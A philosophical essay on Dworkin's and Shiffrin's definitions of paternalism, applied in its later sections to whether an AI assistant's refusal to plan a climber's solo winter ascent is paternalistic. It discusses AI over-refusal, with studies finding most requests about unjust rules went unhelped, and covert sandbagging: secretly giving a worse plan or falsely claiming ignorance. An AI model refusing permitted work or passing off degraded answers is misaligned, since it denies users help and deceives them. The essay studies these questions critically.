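In his 1983 essay, Dworkin also returned to the question of when paternalism is right, using the distinction between soft and hard paternalism that the philosopher Joel Feinberg had stressed. According to Alemany García, Dworkin defined soft paternalism as the view that we may sometimes interfere with people for their own good, but only if they are in some way not competent, and hard paternalism as the view that we may sometimes do so even when they act fully voluntarily.

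The encyclopedia's version of the soft view is stricter. Dworkin says there that a soft paternalist allows the state to interfere only when necessary to determine whether someone is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. He uses Mill's example of a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. If the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him, a soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him go on. A hard paternalist may think it right to keep holding him.

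Pope uses the same terms for kinds of restriction rather than for views about what is right. In his usage, soft paternalism restricts conduct that is not substantially voluntary, and hard paternalism restricts conduct that is. He warns that a writer who says only "paternalism" may endorse a hard paternalist policy while believing it is soft.

Dworkin admitted that his 1972 essay had not made clear whether he was defending soft or hard paternalism. His argument from hypothetical consent had appealed partly to people's ignorance and irrationality, which suggests the soft view. But it had also appealed to how dangerous and irreversible some decisions are, which suggests the hard view, since competent people can make such decisions too.

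Dworkin tests whether the soft view is enough by looking for restrictions that seem right even though the people they restrict seem competent. One is a rule that sailors must wear life preservers. He answers the argument that carelessness costs the public money by saying that the state could require insurance instead. Safety equipment can also raise costs, as when a helmet saves a motorcyclist who then needs expensive treatment. He also considers the distress the rest of us would feel at abandoning people who couldn't pay for their own rescue or treatment. But he defends the rule mainly because it reduces the danger to the sailors while interfering only trivially with their liberty. This is hard paternalism unless the sailors' choices are less voluntary than they look.

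He also withdrew part of his earlier argument about slavery. In 1972 he had said that refusing to enforce a slavery contract protects the man's freedom to make later choices. He later imagined someone who decides, after thinking it over, to live at another person's command, and so exercises his autonomy by being a slave. If this is coherent, we can't appeal to his autonomy to stop him. Dworkin suggested other reasons for not enforcing the contract, such as that few people would want to live in a society that hunts down runaway slaves. He also thought that a would-be slave usually wants slavery as a means to something else and may have miscalculated. He concluded that the argument may never need to rely on hard paternalism, but this conclusion is difficult to reconcile with what he says about the sailors.

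### Three choices in any definition

In his 2013 chapter, Dworkin sets out eight competing definitions, including his own and de Marneffe's. He explains why they differ by listing the choices that anyone defining paternalism must make.

Definitions of paternalism differ on whether the actor's real motive matters. Suppose a tired doctor lies to a dying patient to avoid a long conversation, but would have told the same lie for the patient's sake. A definition based on hypothetical motives counts this as paternalism, but the three-condition analysis does not, because it depends on why the doctor actually lied. The three-condition analysis seems right if we want to judge the doctor, who was being lazy, but the patient ends up with the same false belief whatever the motive.

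Another choice is whether to count a failure to act as paternalistic. Dworkin imagines seeing a car about to hit a man and expecting it to cause only bruises and scrapes. He doesn't push the man out of the way, because the accident will keep the man from a meeting where he would have agreed to a terrible deal. The three-condition analysis allows for omissions, but an omission still has to interfere with liberty or autonomy. Here the car stops the man from getting to his meeting. To say that Dworkin also interfered, we would probably have to assume that he had a duty to push the man out of the way.

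A definition must also settle whether paternalism always violates autonomy, the question that makes the sleeping pills case difficult. Violating autonomy is not enough to make an act paternalistic, since stealing your bicycle interferes with your autonomy but isn't paternalistic.

### Shiffrin's park ranger

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, proposed the definition that Dworkin examines most closely. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), she defends a rule that lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Critics call the rule paternalistic because it protects people from bad bargains they have agreed to. Shiffrin replies that the state may refuse enforcement for its own sake, to avoid helping one party exploit the other. Her reply also works under ordinary definitions of paternalism, as Dworkin notes and she acknowledges, but she still offers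 a new definition.

Shiffrin holds that X acts paternalistically when X substitutes X's own judgment or agency for Y's in a matter legitimately under Y's control, on the ground that X's is better. This drops the requirement that X act for Y's good. In her example, a park ranger can refuse hikers permission to climb a dangerous path. The ranger tells a hiker that he may risk his own life if he likes, but refuses permission because his death would leave his spouse grief-stricken. Shiffrin argues that this is paternalistic because the refusal intrudes on the hiker's decision, and insults him, in the same way as a refusal for his own sake would.

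The definition is quite broad. If an excited colleague interrupts your question at a talk because she can put it better, she acts paternalistically even if she cares only about the question. A thief who wants your money for himself is not paternalistic, because he doesn't claim to know better than you how to spend it, but a thief who gives it to tsunami relief because he thinks you should have done so is paternalistic. Dworkin grants that this sounds absurd, but he sees the reasoning behind it. Your complaint against that thief resembles the one you'd have against someone who took your wallet because he thought you were manic and would waste the money.

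Dworkin responds that protecting the spouse, as the ranger does, is exactly what we normally contrast with paternalism. He also finds the example odd, because if the ranger has the authority to close the path, it isn't clear that the climb was the hiker's decision. Nor is a man's treatment of his wife entirely up to him. He has no right to beat her, and perhaps no right to risk his life in a way that would cause her great grief.

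Dworkin thinks there may be good grounds to classify the two refusals separately, even if they are objectionable for similar reasons. Lying and coercion both bypass a person's reason, but we distinguish them because they work differently. Overruling a man for his own good treats him like a child, while overruling him for the good of others treats him as morally incompetent. Dworkin imagines forcing a passer-by at gunpoint to save a drowning child. If the passer-by has no duty to rescue, this arguably counts as paternalism under Shiffrin's definition, even though he lacks concern for others, not prudence.

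Dworkin also doubts that substituting one's own judgment has to be insulting. Laws that make people wear seat belts or save for retirement are based only on the assumption that people make mistakes, which everyone does. He asks whether it is an insult to correct someone's addition, or to tell a person with a fever to go to the emergency room. These comparisons are weaker, because the person can still ignore the advice. Shiffrin could say that the insult is taking over a decision that belongs to someone else. Dworkin answers that this begs the question, because anyone who defends a seat belt law denies that the decision belongs to the driver alone.

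Dworkin does not claim that this proves Shiffrin's definition wrong. He writes that paternalism is "not a natural kind", and that ordinary usage matters but doesn't settle the definition. A definition has to suit the problem it is for. Deciding when the state may coerce people requires separating laws that protect the person coerced from laws that protect others, and Shiffrin's definition doesn't separate them clearly. Someone asking what doctors owe their patients may care more about who gets to decide. In the encyclopedia, he accepts that we might use one analysis for doctors and patients and another for a ban on unhealthy food.

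## Whether an AI refusal or redirection is paternalism

Suppose an experienced climber asks an AI assistant to plan a solo winter ascent. She is an adult, she knows about avalanches and frostbite, and she has read the forecast. She wants a route, a timetable and a list of equipment. The assistant might respond in any of these ways:

- It warns her about climbing alone in winter and then gives her the plan.
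- It refuses because she might get hurt.
- It refuses because the company behind it might face a lawsuit if she got hurt.
- It says openly that it won't plan this climb, and offers an easier route instead.
- It secretly gives her a worse plan, or falsely says that it doesn't know the mountain, so that she will stay at home.

Dworkin wrote his definitions with legislatures, doctors and families in mind, so readers have to infer from his conditions whether the climber's case is paternalism. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) cites his 1972 essay without applying those conditions. The citation appears in a general warning that paternalism tends to harm autonomy, which is an odd use of an essay that defends some paternalism.

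### Warning her and deceiving her

Giving her the plan with a warning is not paternalistic under either of Dworkin's definitions. The assistant may add the warning purely for her good, but she still gets everything she asked for. In the 2017 version of his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin says that a warning label on a cigarette pack, which is a very similar case, doesn't interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy. He takes the same view of nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, call their approach "libertarian paternalism", but their definition of a nudge has nothing corresponding to his condition about interference. He thinks they could replace "paternalism" with "benevolence" without losing anything important.

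This assumes the warning is true. If the assistant exaggerates the avalanche danger to frighten her off, it is lying to her, which Dworkin generally counts as interference.

Secretly giving her a worse plan is therefore the clearest case of paternalism under the three-condition analysis. The assistant deceives her, she can't have agreed to a deception she doesn't know about, and the only aim is to keep her safe. The 1972 definition fits this case poorly, as it does the case of the lying doctor, because nobody has stopped her from climbing.

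Dworkin's doubts about lies complicate the verdict a little, since the assistant's false claim not to know the mountain concerns only the means to the climber's goal. But Dworkin also mentions a narrower test, for nudges that people don't notice. On that test, a hidden influence limits someone's autonomy if she would reject it on discovering it, and it would then stop working. The climber would throw her plan away if she learned that the assistant had spoiled it.

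The spoiled plan is a poor way to protect her because, unlike the false claim of ignorance, it gives her no reason to ask someone else, and she may follow it up the mountain.

### Whether declining to help interferes with her

An open refusal is harder to classify. One can argue that it leaves her free, because she can still climb the mountain, buy a guidebook, hire a guide or ask another assistant.

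Dworkin gives a similar example in his 2013 chapter on defining paternalism, which Schramme (2015) reprinted in *New Perspectives on Paternalism and Health Care*. He imagines refusing to play tennis with a friend who has recovered from a heart attack, because he thinks it is too dangerous. He uses the example to argue against Shiffrin that overriding someone's judgment need not be an insult, and he doesn't say whether the refusal meets his own condition about interference. It probably doesn't, because the friend isn't entitled to a game with Dworkin and can look for another partner. By the same reasoning, an assistant that won't plan a climb withholds its help without interfering with the user.

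The comparison is imperfect. Dworkin would have to take part in the dangerous activity himself, and he might have to watch his friend collapse. He is also deciding about one friend, while a company that trains an assistant to refuse is deciding for everyone who asks. The company has also invited requests and may have charged the climber for the service.

That last difference matters because how Dworkin classifies cases like benefits in kind seems to depend on what people are entitled to. His clear cases of interference include withholding information "that the person has a right to have". If the climber's subscription entitles her to the plan, refusing it starts to look like interference. But a company can write its terms of service so that she has no such entitlement.

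Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational AI should meet the standard of a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, who has a legal duty to act in another person's best interests. Erickson notes that it currently owes users no such duty. A fiduciary duty would give the climber a legal claim to loyal service, but it could also justify refusing her request in her own interests. Under this proposal, an assistant would refuse to give self-harm advice but could provide information about tobacco or gambling with a warning. Erickson suggests considering whether a harm is acute or chronic, how severe and likely it is, and whether it falls on the user alone. The harm from a fall on a winter route would be acute and severe, but the risk is mostly the climber's own, so these considerations don't settle her case.

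The refusal most plausibly counts as interference when the climber has no good alternative. Today she can usually ask another model, though its answer may be worse. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) studied choices on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models. They found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which allowed lower-quality open-source models to compete for risky requests. The climber could lose this alternative if every model had to follow the same refusal policy.

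Other sources may also become scarcer. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, worry that people will ask AI models privately instead of posting questions in public forums, so the forums' shared archives will stop growing. They are writing about advice on getting around bad rules, but the same could happen to climbers' reports on winter conditions.

A lack of alternatives doesn't seem to be enough to turn a refusal into interference. If the only guide in a valley refuses to take a climber up, her plan may be finished, but he has done the same thing as a guide who refuses when there are nineteen others. If the only pharmacist in town refuses to fill a valid prescription because she thinks the patient would be better off without the drug, we more readily call that interference, probably because patients have a claim to get their prescriptions filled. A lack of alternatives makes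 a refusal more harmful and may be a good reason to give people a claim to help, but the claim is what makes the refusal an interference.

An assistant can also control more than advice. If climbers can get a permit only through an automated system, its refusal to issue one restricts their liberty even in Dworkin's 1972 sense, just as Shiffrin's park ranger does when she closes a path. An open refusal in an ordinary chat doesn't restrict liberty in that sense, because the climber can go elsewhere.

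Offering the easier route is a nudge only if the assistant will also plan the original climb on request. A nudge leaves every option available and about as easy to choose as before, whereas a climber who gets only the easy route has to plan the hard one herself. If the assistant will not plan the original climb, its response is a refusal with a suggestion attached. The suggestion does not interfere with anything, so the response is paternalistic only if a plain refusal would have been.

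### Whose reasons count

A refusal meant to limit the company's liability is not paternalistic under either definition, even if it interferes, because it is not made for the climber's good. Companies have good reason to consider liability. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods. A company facing such suits might refuse to plan winter climbs even if it did not care what happened to climbers.

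If courts held companies liable whenever an informed adult got hurt, the companies would refuse in order to protect themselves. But the law might be impure paternalism, since it would restrict companies to protect their users. By contrast, a law against misleading users about an assistant's safety would resemble the rules on honest advertising that Dworkin does not count as paternalistic.

The climber may not be able to tell a protective refusal from a self-interested one, because both can use the same words. An assistant can say it is worried about her safety even though its developer trained it to refuse for legal reasons. We have to know who is acting to apply Dworkin's condition about motive.

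If the model is the actor, the condition requires it to believe that refusing will benefit her, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. But the model may not need motives. A police officer who fines a motorcyclist for riding without a helmet may not care about the rider, but the law is still paternalistic if the legislature passed it for the rider's sake. We can treat the developer as the legislature and the model as the officer. Erickson similarly argues that fiduciary duties could fall on the companies that design and deploy an assistant rather than on the assistant itself.

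The developers' published rules are some evidence of their reasons, and they mostly favor letting the climber decide. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tell the assistant to point out when a plan seems to conflict with the user's longer-term interests, but to respect the user's final decision. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude asks it to care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. It says Claude should generally err on the side of a person's autonomy when they want help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves. It also tells Claude to be open about declining, and not to pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best.

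Suppose Claude refused to help the climber, despite these rules, because its training had made it too cautious. Anthropic would not have wanted the refusal, so if only the company's reasons count, nobody has acted paternalistically. Yet the climber could fairly complain that Claude had treated her like a child.

One could answer that the model has reasons in a weaker sense, which doesn't require it to care about anyone. If it refuses whenever a plan would endanger the user, and helps when the same plan would not, then danger to the user is in effect its reason for refusing. This makes sense of her complaint, but it stretches Dworkin's wording, which requires the actor to believe something about the person's good.

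A third party is often involved, because developers license their models to operators, businesses that build products on them. An outdoor retailer might tell its chatbot not to discuss winter climbing because its insurer objects, while the developer has separately trained the model to be cautious for users' sake. Either the instruction or the training would be enough to make the chatbot refuse.

Under the three-condition analysis, such a refusal is not paternalistic, because we cannot say that it happened only for the climber's good. If the company had also considered the danger to mountain rescuers, that would be enough for the same result. This makes the condition too easy to escape. The climber would hardly feel less patronized on learning that the company was also worried about its insurance. Pope's requirement that a restriction be "primarily" for the person's good gives a better answer.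 Under de Marneffe's definition, we would have to decide whether the liability risk alone justified the refusal.

### Refusals that have little to do with the user's good

Some refusals are objectionable without being paternalistic. Pattison and colleagues tested how models respond when people ask for help evading rules that don't deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests, including some about fair rules as a control, and collected answers from 18 model configurations from seven families. They used another model to judge whether each answer gave the user advice they could act on.

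The models failed to help with 75.4% of the requests about bad rules, either by refusing or by offering only sympathy and general information. They failed to help with 59.6% of the requests that involved no independently dangerous knowledge. In more than half of the unhelpful answers, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience and declined anyway.

A refusal that defers to a rule or protects other people is not for the tenant's own good, so it fails Dworkin's condition about motive, though the tenant may reasonably feel that the assistant has taken the landlord's side. Some of these refusals probably were meant to protect the user. The judge marked about 70% of the unhelpful answers as mentioning a harm separate from breaking the rule, a figure Pattison and colleagues consider too high. That category mixes dangers to the user, such as legal trouble, with other harms, so it doesn't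 show how many of the refusals were paternalistic.

### Whether consent could justify the paternalistic cases

The climber presumably accepted terms of service that let the company refuse requests. This is a kind of consent, but like citizens' consent to an elected government, it is too open-ended to justify any particular refusal, and it certainly doesn't cover secretly spoiling a plan.

Her own instruction is much better evidence of consent. Suppose that in October, after a friend died in an avalanche, she told the assistant never to plan a solo winter climb for her, whatever she said later. If she asks for one in January, the assistant has her prior consent to refuse, so refusing is no more paternalistic than Odysseus's crew keeping him tied to the mast. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to hold them to their own higher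 goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals.

But she may have spent the autumn training and thinking it over, and she may have changed her mind for good reasons. Odysseus's crew knew the songs had taken away his judgment, whereas the assistant has only her messages to go on. The assistant could remind her of the instruction and ask her to confirm the next day that she wants to cancel it. This works like the waiting period Dworkin proposed for suicide, and it leaves the decision with her.

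Without an instruction, we have to ask what fully rational people would accept, and Dworkin's argument mostly favors the climber. He thought people were entitled to take certain risks, including mountain climbing. His safeguards also count against refusal, because they require the company to show how likely the harm is and to choose the least restrictive way of preventing it. An assistant that knows nothing about her skill or the snow conditions can hardly show how likely the harm is, and warning her before giving her the plan is less restrictive than refusing.

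Rational people might accept more interference when a choice may not be informed or calm. If the assistant can't tell whether she knows about avalanches, it can ask, which serves the same purpose as holding back the man at the damaged bridge and is almost no burden to her. The situation is different if she says she doesn't care whether she comes back. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) generally want AI to support people's own judgment, but they say immediate safety should come first when someone is in an acute crisis.

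That leaves later endorsement, the idea behind Dworkin's "wager", but research on what users think of refusals mostly measures approval at the time. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to imagine asking a question with a harmless or malicious motive, then showed them prewritten answers ranging from a flat refusal to full help. Each person rated eight answers immediately after reading them, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

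People liked full help best, whatever motive they were assigned. Among the refusals, they preferred what the researchers call partial compliance, an answer that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague". It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. This should worry anyone who wants to use approval to justify refusals, because the refusal people liked best is also the closest to the secretly spoiled plan. They may have liked it partly because they didn't notice it was a refusal.

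Users don't seem to mind an open warning, though. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 comparisons in which users of the site Chatbot Arena chose between two models' answers. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 38% of the time, about as often as ordinary answers (36%). Refusals on ethical grounds won only 8% of the time. These are also immediate judgments, and the ethical grounds include harm to others as well as to the user.

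Sharma and colleagues give a reason to distrust users' immediate approval. They used an automated tool to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were rated positively more often than average.

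In about fifty of these cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to partners or relatives, and frequently returned to the same conversation to say things like "I regretted it instantly". Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in this way. But most users who came to believe conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement expressed no regret, and their ratings were above average. Their continued approval is weak evidence that the help was good for them, since the conversations that misled them may also have produced it.

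This weakens the objection that a refusal must be wrong because the user dislikes it, but it doesn't show that people come to endorse refusals. The regrets concern help that people received, and the study could detect them only when someone returned to the same conversation. To test Dworkin's wager on the climber, researchers would have to ask climbers what they thought of the refusal months later, including those who found a plan elsewhere and came home safely.
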